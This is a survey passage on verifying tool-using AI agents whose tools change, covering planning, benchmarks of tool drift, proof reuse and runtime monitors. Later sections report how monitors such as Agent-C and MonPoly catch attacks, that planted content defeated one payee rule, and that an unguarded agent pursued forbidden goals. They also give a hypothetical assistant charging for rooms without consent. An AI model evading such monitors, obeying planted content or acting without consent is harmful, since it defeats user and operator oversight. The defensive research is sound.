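- **One agent.** If the agent's relation is an equivalence relation, only the combinations of facts it considers possible matter, as Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021), in *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, note. With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations and so at most 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty sets of them. The search eventually runs out of new situations, though for ten statements this number already has 309 digits.
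- **Preconditions about facts only.** If preconditions don't mention knowledge or belief, the problem is decidable with any number of agents. It is PSPACE-complete if, in addition, the actions change no facts, as Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber showed in 2016. They also showed that preconditions of the form "a knows that b knows" are enough to make it undecidable again.
- **Limited nesting.** A planner may consider beliefs about beliefs only up to a fixed depth. According to Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, most planners based on search impose restrictions of this kind, and some can then translate the problem into classical planning.

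An operator's rule "if the assistant doesn't know that `send_mail` is gone, notify it" tests what the assistant knows, so it falls outside the second group. Limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested seems the easiest restriction to accept with one operator and a few assistants, because the scheduling task depends little on what one agent believes about another's beliefs about a third.

Decidable problems can still take too long to solve. Briglia and colleagues trained a neural network on graphs of epistemic states to estimate how many steps remain to the goal. Their planner uses these estimates to explore the most promising states first. This speeds up the search for some plans but doesn't change which problems are decidable.

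### Learning what an action does

When nobody can supply a model of a new or altered tool, the agent has to build one from experience. The simplest case is a deterministic action whose effects the agent can observe completely. Suppose the assistant calls `book_room` and sees the following change:

| Fact | Before | After | What the action may have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room is free | True | False | Made it false |
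| Meeting has a room | False | True | Made it true |
| Invitation is out | True | True | Made it true, or left it alone |

One call shows how the tool affects the first two facts. To learn whether it affects the third, the assistant must call the tool again when no invitation is out. If calling the tool when the room is taken changes nothing, the tool's effects must depend on whether the room is free. The learned event model then needs two events: one that requires a free room and books it, and one that requires a taken room and changes nothing.

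Bolander and Gierasimczuk showed in 2015 that an agent can learn with certainty, in finite time, what a deterministic action does. With n true-or-false facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, and an agent that has tried the action in all of them knows its effects. If an action has several possible outcomes, the agent can settle on the correct model but can never be certain of it, because there might be an outcome it hasn't seen yet.

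Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman extend this to agents that see only part of each state and must also learn which facts they can observe. They distinguish learning what the agent will directly observe after an action from learning what it could also infer from earlier actions. They assume that actions are deterministic, observations are never wrong, and the agent can try every action in every state. Trying something impossible has no effect, as when someone pushes a locked door or an agent calls a tool that has been withdrawn.

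None of this allows for an action that changes. If the same call gives two different results in what looks like the same state, a learner that assumes determinism must conclude that some unobserved fact was different. That fact could be a mode, and the old observations would then be useful again when the mode returns. But if the developer has permanently rewritten the tool, the old observations are misleading and the learner should discard them. The learner may not be able to tell from the observations alone which explanation is right, just as it can't tell from a shorter tool list when a tool disappeared.

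### Experiments with changing tools

Several research groups have tested how language-model agents cope with such changes, which are common. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the initial tools had been modified or deprecated by the latest version. They then gave twelve language models 201 tasks on 123 servers, first with the original versions and then after three and five rounds of changes. A language model made the changes by rewriting the servers' code, and a second one scored the agents from 1 to 10.

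After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by roughly a third. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 on average, while removing one lowered them by 0.13. However, each attempt starts with an empty history, so the agents had no habits from earlier attempts to unlearn. The scores therefore show that the changed tool sets were harder to use, but not that agents adapt badly to a change. Liu and colleagues also wrote and filtered the tasks to suit the original servers, which could account for part of the decline.

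Other experiments also found that extra tools do more harm than missing ones. *TabAgent* (2026) tested a small classifier that shortlists tools for an agent. Removing half of the tools that a task didn't need raised the classifier's precision from 0.793 to 0.846. Renaming tools lowered precision by 24 to 43 percentage points when the classifier lost its record of how often each tool had been useful, but did almost no damage when that record carried over to the new name. An operator who renames a tool should therefore link the new name to the old one in the agent's software. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept their accuracy under renaming more steadily than models trained to imitate examples.

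Retrying a tool call helps little unless the agent learns why it failed. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests agents with renamed parameters, outdated examples in tool descriptions and added distracting tools. Its repair program checks each call against the current interface and returns a list of errors to the model so that it can try again. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, this raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813 on 300 dialogue tasks and from 0.580 to 0.805 on 200 single calls. In separate runs, repeating the request unchanged reached only 0.727 and 0.610.

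That comparison is a little unfair to retrying, because the researchers set the model to give its most likely answer each time, so the same request would usually produce the same call. In a better comparison, they told the model that its call was invalid and listed the available tools, and it reached 0.753 and 0.625. The program can repair only calls that visibly break the rules of the interface. Such calls accounted for 20 of the 22 failures caused by the changes in the first test and all 45 in the second, but the changes never altered what a tool does.

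Tian and colleagues tested the case closest to the broken `book_room`. Their 1,106 tasks contain faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting sources, but all remain solvable. The best of twelve models solved 51.3%. After the first failed call, the models called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, but how often a model did this had little relation to its overall performance. On a subset of 200 tasks with five models, giving a failed agent ten more rounds added 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while giving it a short description of the fault instead added 25.5 to 35.5. In the hidden-mode model's terms, these agents could often act well once someone told them the mode, but they were bad at inferring it.

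Inference is harder still when a fault produces no error. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Kraishan injected different faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible but wrong values far less often than explicit errors. In the calculation for `book_room`, the equivalent would be a broken tool that reports success. The assistant would then become more confident in the tool with every call.

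An agent can also look for tools while it works. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) lets the model write a request whenever it lacks a tool, naming the kind of server and the operation it needs. A search program compares the request with the descriptions of 2,797 tools and adds the best match to the model's context. On one benchmark, this used 98% fewer tokens than showing the model every tool. Such an agent can use a tool that the operator added a minute ago if it detects that it lacks a tool and the search index is up to date.

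Agents that learn procedures from experience have to unlearn old ones when their tools change. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,588 tasks and six successive versions of a large tool set, in which services rename, split and merge their tools. The version stays fixed during each task. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, solved 42.3% of the tasks. Its search returned about 90% of the tools it needed, but four out of five tools it returned were irrelevant.

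Qiao and colleagues also compared four methods that store learned procedures. All four helped at first, but they helped unevenly in later versions. In the third version, on tasks whose shortest solution had just become longer, two methods scored zero, while the same model without stored procedures scored about 11%. The researchers then tried three ways of maintaining a library of procedures as the tools changed. With DeepSeek-V3.2, leaving the library alone gave an average success rate of 33.9%, rebuilding it for each version gave 34.6%, and editing only the affected parts gave 36.8%.

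The differences are small, but editing also did best with GPT-5.5, where rebuilding did worse than doing nothing. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's algorithm discards everything at each restart because any part of the process may have changed in their setting. In Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, each new version leaves most tools unchanged, so most of what the agent has learned is still true. Every original function also remains available in some form, so the benchmark doesn't test what an agent does when the operator withdraws `send_mail` without a substitute. A task counts as solved if the agent made all the required changes, even if it also made others, so an assistant that booked two rooms instead of one could still pass.

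## Which verified properties survive a change, and which must be checked again?

An agent that replans or relearns after a change may keep working, but a proof about it from before the change may no longer hold. Suppose a verifier has proved two properties of the scheduling assistant: "no room is charged without consent" and "the user can be notified". The operator then withdraws `send_mail` and adds `book_room`. Checking everything again is often slow and sometimes unnecessary. How much rechecking is needed depends on whether the change removes or adds runs, and on whether the property is about all runs or the existence of one.

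### Removing and adding behaviour

Suppose the operator removes some transitions from the transition system M and changes nothing else, and call the result M′. Every step in M′ is also a step in M, so every run of M′ is a run of M. Any property that is true of all runs of M, including "eventually" properties as well as "always" properties, is therefore true of all runs of M′.

The result is only useful if every state keeps a successor. Runs are infinite, so no run can include a state without a successor, and a proof about runs doesn't cover what happens there. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a silent action that leads from the dead end back to itself. But that loop is a new transition, so it can make a verified property false. In the first version of the scheduling example, the assistant always mailed as soon as the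 participants agreed, so `send_mail` was the only transition out of the agreed state. Withdrawing `send_mail` and adding the loop creates a run that stays in the agreed state forever, so "always (agreed → eventually mailed)" becomes false.

Fairness assumptions can cause the same problem without a dead end. Suppose the assistant may either wait or send mail, and the verifier ignores runs in which the assistant has infinitely many chances to send mail but never does. Once `send_mail` is gone, the assistant has no such chances, so a run in which it waits forever counts as fair and the verifier must include it.

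By contrast, a property that requires at least one suitable run, such as "the user can be notified", may fail when an action is withdrawn, because the withdrawal may remove every such run. Adding an action leaves every old run in place, so this property still holds, but the new runs may violate properties that must hold for all runs.

| Property | After losing `send_mail` | After gaining `book_room` |
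|---|---|---|
| No room is charged without consent | Survives | Check again |
| The user can be notified | Check again | Survives |
| From every reachable state, the user can be notified | Check again | Check again |

The third property requires all reachable states to have some route to the user, so either kind of change can break it. Withdrawing a tool may cut a state's only route, and adding a tool may make it possible to reach a state that never had one.

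The same asymmetry appears in abstraction, because merging states can add runs but never removes any. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a counter x that goes up or down by 1 at each step. In a coarse model x can be 0 after three steps, but in a more detailed one it can't. They use the set-theory term *button* for a formula that, once true, stays true however much detail the modeller adds. If we apply the term to withdrawals, "no room is charged without consent" is a button. So is "the user can never be notified", because once withdrawals have cut every route to the user, further withdrawals can't restore one.

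Rechecking a property after an addition can take little work if the original proof used an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true in every starting state, is preserved by every transition and implies the property. When the operator adds a tool, the verifier first checks whether the new transitions preserve the invariant. If they do, the old proof still works.

For `book_room`, this check probably fails. The assistant previously had no way to charge for a room, so the simplest invariant was "nobody has paid for a room", which the first booking breaks. The verifier needs another invariant, such as "if the user has paid, she has consented", and must test it against the old actions too. Suppose an old action starts a new meeting and resets the record of consent. This was harmless while nobody could pay, but now it can leave a user who has paid with no recorded consent, so the property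 fails even if `book_room` always asks first. The modeller could fix this by recording consent separately for each booking.

An operator who expects to switch some tools on and off can prepare for this with *Kripke modal transition systems*, which Piribauer and Zschuppe mention as related work. In these systems, *may* transitions cover everything that might be possible, and *must* transitions cover only what will certainly remain possible. In the scheduling example, messages in the chat window could be must transitions, and calls to `send_mail` and `book_room` could be may transitions. The verifier proves "no room is charged without consent" for all may transitions. For the third property in the table, the verifier checks that every state reachable by may transitions has a path of must transitions to a state where the user has been notified. Both results then hold for any combination of the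 optional tools, but the modeller has to describe `book_room` before the operator adds it.

Removing possible runs can break secrecy, so secrecy is an exception to the rule for properties of all runs. An agent's knowledge depends on which other runs are possible, and it can increase when some are removed. In the conference system, suppose an author sees a gap in the list of papers, and there are two possible explanations for it. If the operator removes the runs with one explanation, the author can infer the other. A verifier must therefore recheck "the author never learns who the reviewer is" after a withdrawal.

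### Abilities that depend on other agents

The ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true when group A has a strategy that achieves φ whatever the others do. If φ is only about runs and the agents know the current state, the group keeps this ability when its members gain actions or the others lose some. It may lose the ability when its members lose actions or the others gain some.

Withdrawing a tool from one agent can therefore give another agent a new ability. Suppose the user can cancel every booking. The assistant then cannot guarantee that a booking stands, and the operator may have verified this inability as a safeguard. If the operator withdraws the user's `cancel` action, the safeguard fails, although the system has no new runs. *Refinement Modal Logic* (2012) discusses *alternating refinement*, which restricts one agent's behaviour and leaves the others' intact. The restricted agent gains no new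 abilities, but the other agents may.

Redirecting a single transition can change agents' abilities even if the possible sequences of states stay the same. *Changing the Rules of the Game*, by Galimullin and colleagues, gives an example in which two agents each choose a or b in state s. Matching choices lead to state t, and different choices leave the system in s, so neither agent alone can keep it in s. If the transition for "both choose a" is redirected back to s, the first agent can keep the system in s by always choosing a. The system can still either stay in s or move to t, so checking its possible runs would not detect the change. Abilities also need careful checking after grants and revocations in ATL-D, and formulas that nest one group's ability inside another's must be checked again after most changes.

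### Comparing an old version with a new one

When a developer replaces a tool, the new version usually has different internal states, so the verifier can't simply list which transitions disappeared. *Simulation* compares two models step by step instead. A model M simulates M′ if some relation R between their states meets three conditions:

- R relates every starting state of M′ to a starting state of M.
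- Related states satisfy the same basic statements.
- If R relates s′ to s and M′ can go from s′ to t′, then M can go from s to some t such that R relates t′ to t.

We can then match each run of M′ with a run of M, step by step, so any property that holds for every run of M also holds for every run of M′. Removing transitions is the special case in which R relates each state to itself.

Suppose the model of the old mail tool allowed every message to either arrive or bounce. The new tool has a main server and a backup, and a message bounces only when both are down. We can relate each state of the new tool to the old state with the same facts about the mail, ignoring the condition of the servers. Because the old model allowed both outcomes, every step of the new tool has a matching step in the old model, so the old proof of "no mail goes out without approval" still applies. If the new tool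 can also deliver a message twice, the old model has no step to match the second delivery, and simulation fails. The property may still be true, but the verifier has to prove it another way.

For a component that exchanges messages with others, the direction of the comparison differs between inputs, which the others choose, and outputs, which the component chooses. In an *alternating simulation*, the new component must accept every input that the old one accepted, and may produce only outputs that the old one could produce. An example in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019) shows that comparing sequences of inputs and outputs isn't enough. One component reaches a state where it can output either x or y, while the other reaches either a state that allows only x or a state that allows only y. The second component can produce every sequence that the first can,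 but none of its states allows both outputs, so there is no alternating simulation from the first to the second.

### Replacing one component under a contract

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* avoids comparing whole systems. The verifier proves that one component guarantees a property G whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and separately that the other components satisfy A. Together, these proofs show that the combined system satisfies G. If a developer replaces one of the other components, the verifier has to repeat only the proof of A.

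For the room charges, the contract could have two parts:

1. The booking server charges the user only for a call that carries a valid consent code.
2. The consent form issues a code only when the user agrees, and each code is valid for one booking.

Together, the two parts of the contract imply that no room is charged without consent. A new server has to meet only the first part, and a new consent form only the second. Neither part mentions the language model, so a developer can replace the model without redoing the proof, provided the new one can't forge a code. Properties outside the contract may still fail after a change. For example, a server that meets the first part may take an hour to book a room, which would violate a deadline property.

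Two components can also rely on each other's guarantees. This reasoning is sound for properties of the form "nothing bad happens" if both guarantees hold at the start and each component keeps its guarantee at step n + 1 whenever the other has kept its own up to step n. By induction, both guarantees then always hold. The same reasoning fails for properties of the form "something good eventually happens". If the assistant will eventually book once the user consents, and the user will eventually consent once the assistant books, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

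Contracts work only if the modeller describes the components separately. Abd Alrahman and Piterman describe their reconfigurable robots this way, with an operator that combines individual agents into a system. They intend it to support reasoning about agents whose surroundings aren't fully known.

### Putting new measurements into an old formula

Some changes alter the probabilities of a system's steps but not which steps are possible. For these cases, *parametric model checking*, which Daws introduced in 2005, computes a formula before deployment. The model is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, but with some of the probabilities replaced by symbols such as p. The algorithm removes the intermediate states one by one and adds up the probabilities of the paths through them.

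Suppose the assistant calls `book_room` and tries once more if the first call fails. Each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the other. The first call succeeds with probability p, and the second is both needed and successful with probability (1 − p)p. The total is

p + (1 − p)p = 1 − (1 − p)².

If the operator requires a success rate of at least 0.95, the requirement holds at p = 0.8, where the formula gives 0.96, but fails at p = 0.75, where it gives 0.9375. The success rate increases with p, so during deployment the assistant only has to check whether p is at least 1 − √0.05, or about 0.776.

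A loop puts a fraction in the formula for the probability of success. If each call succeeds with probability p, locks the account with probability q, and otherwise leads to another attempt, the probability x of eventual success satisfies x = p + (1 − p − q)x, so x = p/(p + q).

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies this method to robots that have little time and power during a mission. The computationally intensive symbolic calculation is done before the mission, so the robot only has to substitute measured values. *QANAD* (2024) distinguishes *observable* parameters, which the system measures while it runs, from *controllable* ones, which engineers fix at design time. In the booking example, p is observable and the number of retries is controllable. At p = 0.75, a second retry would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.984, so an engineer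 who had allowed for such a low p could have met the requirement.

The answer depends on how accurately p is estimated. If 80 out of 100 calls succeed, p is probably near 0.8, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. The success rate could then be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98, so 100 calls aren't enough to tell whether the requirement holds.

The assumption that calls succeed or fail independently matters even more. In the earlier example with a hidden mode, the probability that a call to `book_room` succeeds fell from 0.86 to 0.62 after one failure. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts a success rate of 0.98 with p = 0.86. The actual rate is about 0.946, just below the requirement.

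Adding a tool usually requires a new formula. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (2018) points out that Daws allowed the probabilities to vary but not the graph of possible steps. Even setting a probability to zero can cause trouble, since p/(p + q) is undefined when p and q are both 0, although the actual probability of success is 0. For systems whose structure changes often, *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) recommends *statistical model checking*, which simulates many runs and counts how often a property holds. Nobody has to rebuild the model, but the result is approximate.

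### Agents that revise their own action descriptions

An agent may also find that one of its actions no longer has the effect its plans depend on. Stringer, Dennis and colleagues study this problem in *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. These agents have explicit beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing and the plans for achieving them). A programmer writes the plans in advance. The researchers use the BDI language Gwendolen, whose programs can be verified with the AJPF model checker.

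In Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues's *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, a robot patrols numbered waypoints. The action `move(0, 1)` has the precondition that the robot is at waypoint 0 and the postcondition that it is at waypoint 1 instead. An obstacle then appears, and the robot keeps ending up at waypoint 3. It adapts in four steps:

1. After each action, the agent compares its beliefs with the postcondition and records the result in a log of fixed length.
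2. When the recent failures of an action reach a threshold, such as four, the agent treats its description as out of date.
3. The agent looks at what happened in the failed attempts, gives more weight to recent ones, and adopts the result with the highest total as the new postcondition.
4. A planner searches for actions that achieve the old postcondition, and the agent puts them into every plan that used the failed action.

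In this case the robot learns that `move(0, 1)` leads to waypoint 3, so the planner replaces that action with `move(0, 1)` followed by `move(3, 1)`. This replacement builds on a mechanism from *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, 2019).

In a simulation with five waypoints, where `move(0, 1)` led to waypoint 2, the agent repaired its plan in 3 of 10 runs when each optional route was available with probability 10%. At probabilities of 50% or higher, it succeeded in 9 or 10 runs. *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (Stringer, 2025) describes larger tests and reports in its conclusions that an average of 55% of agents completed their missions after every available action had failed. Its abstract instead reports an average *increase* of 55%, which is a different measure. In a hallway with few alternative routes, only 8% completed the mission.

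These tests measure whether the agent finishes its task. They do not establish that a repaired plan is safe. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) assumed that a changed agent must be verified again and planned to use AJPF for this, but hoped to find conditions under which verification could be skipped. Stringer's thesis did not evaluate the verification of learned programs, and Stringer concedes there that the aim of preserving safety properties was not entirely met. AJPF is usually slow, so it might be practical only when the agent has idle time.

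The method also assumes that the agent perceives its surroundings accurately and can tell when an action has finished and whether it worked. If a sensor wrongly reports waypoint 3, the robot learns a false description. For systems such as drones, where a failed attempt may be dangerous, Stringer recommends a controlled stop instead of learning.

A repair can achieve the failed action's postcondition and still break the plan. The planner checks only that postcondition, so the replacement may have side effects that prevent a later action. In the scheduling example, suppose `send_mail` fails and the planner replaces it with `book_room`, which also sends the participants a message. The replacement achieves "participants notified", but it also charges for a room.

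Simulation suggests one case in which verification can be skipped. If the verified model already allowed every step of the replacement from the same state, the repair adds no runs. This condition is hard to meet. The repaired patrol passes through waypoint 3 on its way to waypoint 1, which matters if waypoint 3 is a restricted area.

Stringer and colleagues suggest verifying the plans in advance with placeholder actions that may do anything, up to a chosen number of steps. This would cover any repair of that length, but the model would become very large, and the programmer would have to write safeguards against outcomes that can never occur.

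### A language model inside the agent

A model checker can analyse a Gwendolen agent because the agent's plans specify when it will act. A language model has no such plans, but a verifier can assume that the model may make any available call in any state. If the booking server rejects calls without a consent code, the verifier can then prove that no room is charged without consent, and the proof covers any language model the developer installs later. However, the assumption also allows the model to wait forever, so the verifier can't prove that the assistant will ever book a room.

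To prove more, the verifier has to describe how a particular language model behaves, and withdrawing a tool can then add runs. The list of tools is part of the model's input, so removing `send_mail` may change how the model uses the others. Suppose the model always asked for consent by mail before booking. Without `send_mail`, it might book without asking. The remaining tools allow fewer runs than before, but the assistant would now produce one it never produced with both tools. Success rates measured before the withdrawal may no longer apply either, because the model's input was different.

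The verifier can instead check each plan that the language model proposes before the assistant carries it out. The proof then doesn't depend on how the model chose the plan, but each new plan needs a new check, and the checker needs an accurate formal description of the tools. If the description of `book_room` leaves out the charge, the checker will approve a plan that books a room without asking the user. Accurate descriptions are hard to generate automatically. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. They found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task, though they rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

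## What can be checked only while the agent runs?

A proof that covers every language model a developer might install leaves some questions open, such as whether the assistant will ever book a room. Others depend on events nobody can predict, such as whether the user approves. *Runtime verification* tries to settle such questions by observing the actual run. A program called a *runtime monitor* reads the events one at a time and reports after each whether a temporal formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided.

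### From a formula to a monitor

Let u be the part of the run that has happened so far. The monitor's verdict on a formula φ depends on how the run could continue:

- *Satisfied*: φ is true of every infinite run that begins with u.
- *Violated*: φ is false of every infinite run that begins with u.
- *Undecided*: φ is true of some of these runs and false of others.

An algorithm builds the monitor by translating φ and its negation into two automata, each of which accepts exactly the runs where its formula is true. It then works out which of their states can still lead to acceptance and combines the results into one finite-state machine. The monitor's memory therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run.

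The rule "never send before approval" can be written as "((not sent) until approved) or always (not sent)". Its monitor needs only three states. It starts in "undecided" and moves permanently to "satisfied" if the approval comes first or to "violated" if the mail is sent first.

| Step | Event | Never send before approval | The user is eventually answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a meeting | Undecided | Undecided |
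| 2 | The assistant reads the calendar | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 | The participants agree on a time | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | The assistant mails the participants without approval | Violated | Undecided |

Nothing after step 4 can repair the first violation. To prevent it and not just report it, the monitor has to check the call at step 4 before the mail goes out. The second property is satisfied as soon as the assistant answers the user, but no finite run can violate it, because the answer might still come at the next step.

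### Which properties can a monitor decide?

A property is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would show that it is satisfied or violated. Both properties in the table are monitorable, although the second may stay undecided forever. "Whenever the user asks a question, an answer eventually follows" is not monitorable, because a missing answer may still arrive and the user may ask another question after every answer.

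If every question has a deadline of ten steps, the monitor can report a violation after ten steps without an answer. It can also report a violation when a session ends with a question still open, because that question will stay unanswered.

A monitor can't check properties about knowledge from the one run it reads, because what an agent knows depends on which other runs are possible. For example, to detect that an author has worked out who reviewed her paper, the monitor would also need a model of those other runs.

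### Dividing the work with a model checker

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) cites the slogan "model check what you can, runtime verify the rest" from a 2014 position paper by Hinrichs and colleagues. One way to follow it is to monitor the assumptions behind a proof. In the earlier contract for room charges, the proof assumed that the booking server charges only for calls with a valid consent code. A monitor can check that every charge comes with a code. If a charge has no code, the operator learns that the proof no longer applies, even if nobody announced a change to the server.

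Ferrando and Malvone study what groups of agents can achieve. When agents see only part of the state and their strategies may use memory, no algorithm can answer every such question in ATL. Their procedure finds parts of the model where the agents do see the full state and checks part of the formula there. A monitor checks the rest during the run. Suppose the question is whether the assistant can reach a state where it and the user can book a room. The model checker finds states where they have this ability, and the monitor checks whether the run reaches one.

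The monitor judges only the current run, but its verdict also gives some information about the model. If the run achieves the goal, all the agents together can achieve it, because they could take the same actions again. If the run violates the goal, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ goal is false, so the goal is not guaranteed without cooperation. Ferrando and Malvone point out that a larger group might still succeed after such a failure. Neither result shows whether the assistant could achieve the goal alone.

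A model can also help a monitor reach a verdict sooner. An ordinary monitor considers every continuation, including ones the agent can't produce. If the operator has permanently withdrawn the only tool for answering the user, an ordinary monitor still can't decide whether "the user is eventually answered" holds. A monitor that considers only the continuations in an accurate model can report the violation at once. But if the model is out of date, perhaps because the operator has since added a chat tool, this verdict may be wrong.

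### Checking a plan before the first tool call

Three systems for language-model agents apply these ideas at different times. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) runs its check the earliest, before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which one language model turns the user's request into a short program and a second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite transition system and verifies it with a model checker. If a property fails, the first model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the program.

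Because CaMeLoT checks the whole plan, it can settle properties that a monitor would leave undecided, such as "every incident ticket is eventually resolved or escalated". But it treats tools as black boxes, so it can show only that every path through the plan contains the necessary call, not that the call will succeed. It also assumes that any branch or loop condition can go either way, so it may reject a safe plan.

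CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still checks those. On 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, both systems completed 42 and both blocked 17. Nine succeeded only under CaMeLoT and seven only under CaMeL. In the other 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Used together, the systems complete only the 42, because a plan has to pass both checks. Nikolaou and colleagues switched off the repair of rejected plans for this comparison, so the full system might complete more.

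### Checking each call and each result

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is generating it. The rules can require, for example, that the agent identify a customer before looking up that customer's order. A solver receives the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call, and determines whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

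The experiments used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline. They compared Agent-C with unrestricted agents, with AgentSpec, which applies programmed rules to calls, and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the calls. Agent-C followed the rules in every test. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each system completed without breaking a rule.

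| Model and tasks | Unrestricted | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 9.6 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 17.0 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 43.5 |

This measure counts a task as failed if the agent broke a rule, so it doesn't show how many tasks the unrestricted agents completed by breaking a rule. In retail tests where a simulated user pursued a forbidden goal, the unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent carried it out in 29% of cases, while the agent with Agent-C did so in none. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

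Agent-C can't force a model to make a call that a rule requires later in the run. If the model stops before making that call, the run ends with an error. The proof that a finished run follows the rules covers only runs that end without an error.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also checks what a tool returns. It keeps a table of trusted facts and gives each tool a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. For example, the precondition of `book_room` might be that the table records a free room and the user's consent, and the postcondition might be that the result contains a booking number. The agent can choose only tools whose preconditions are true, and a result enters the table only if it meets the postcondition.

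Rejecting a result does not undo the call. If the server books the room but returns a malformed confirmation, the table won't show the booking, and the assistant may book a second room. A contract also can't require that a call take place.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate succeeded on 35.5%, 45.5% and 90.0% of tasks in three parts of the MCP-Universe benchmark. The best of five other methods for planning and using tools reached 30.0%, 39.4% and 85.0%. These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how often a contract prevented a harmful call.

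### What happens when a monitor intervenes

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested how seven language models respond to a monitor that blocks tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic, and a temporal specification set which calls the agent had to make and in what order. It also contained "eventually" constraints, which the monitor evaluated only at the end of the run. The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfies.

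Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the monitor only scored the finished run. Under "block and warn", the monitor blocked a violating call but allowed it if the model repeated the same call unchanged. Under "soft block", the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

| Model | Score only | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
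| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but satisfied only 15.3% of the constraints on the overall order of calls.

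The paper describes soft block as the worst setting for four models, although its table shows this for only three. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the poor results to runs that ended before the model could recover. They also warn that stopping a real process halfway can do harm. For example, the scheduling assistant might have booked and paid for a room but not yet invited anyone.

### False alarms

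Monitors also cause problems when they flag harmless behaviour. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing monitor, MonPoly, to recorded runs from published security benchmarks. Its five general rules require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a setting. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in another collection, STAC. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

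Many of these alarms occur because the user in AgentDojo writes a single message at the start and can't approve anything later. Every risky action therefore breaks a rule, and the temporal part of the rule has no effect. In τ-bench, where users can reply, 52.5% of recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything, so the false-alarm rate might be lower for an assistant that can ask its user.

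More specific rules can also reduce false alarms. On the banking tasks, the general rule about payments flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only payments to payees missing from earlier account data caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. In further tests, planted content defeated this rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. A stricter version, which accepted only values returned by the agent's own lookups, held up in all the tested cases, with the same detection and false alarm rates.

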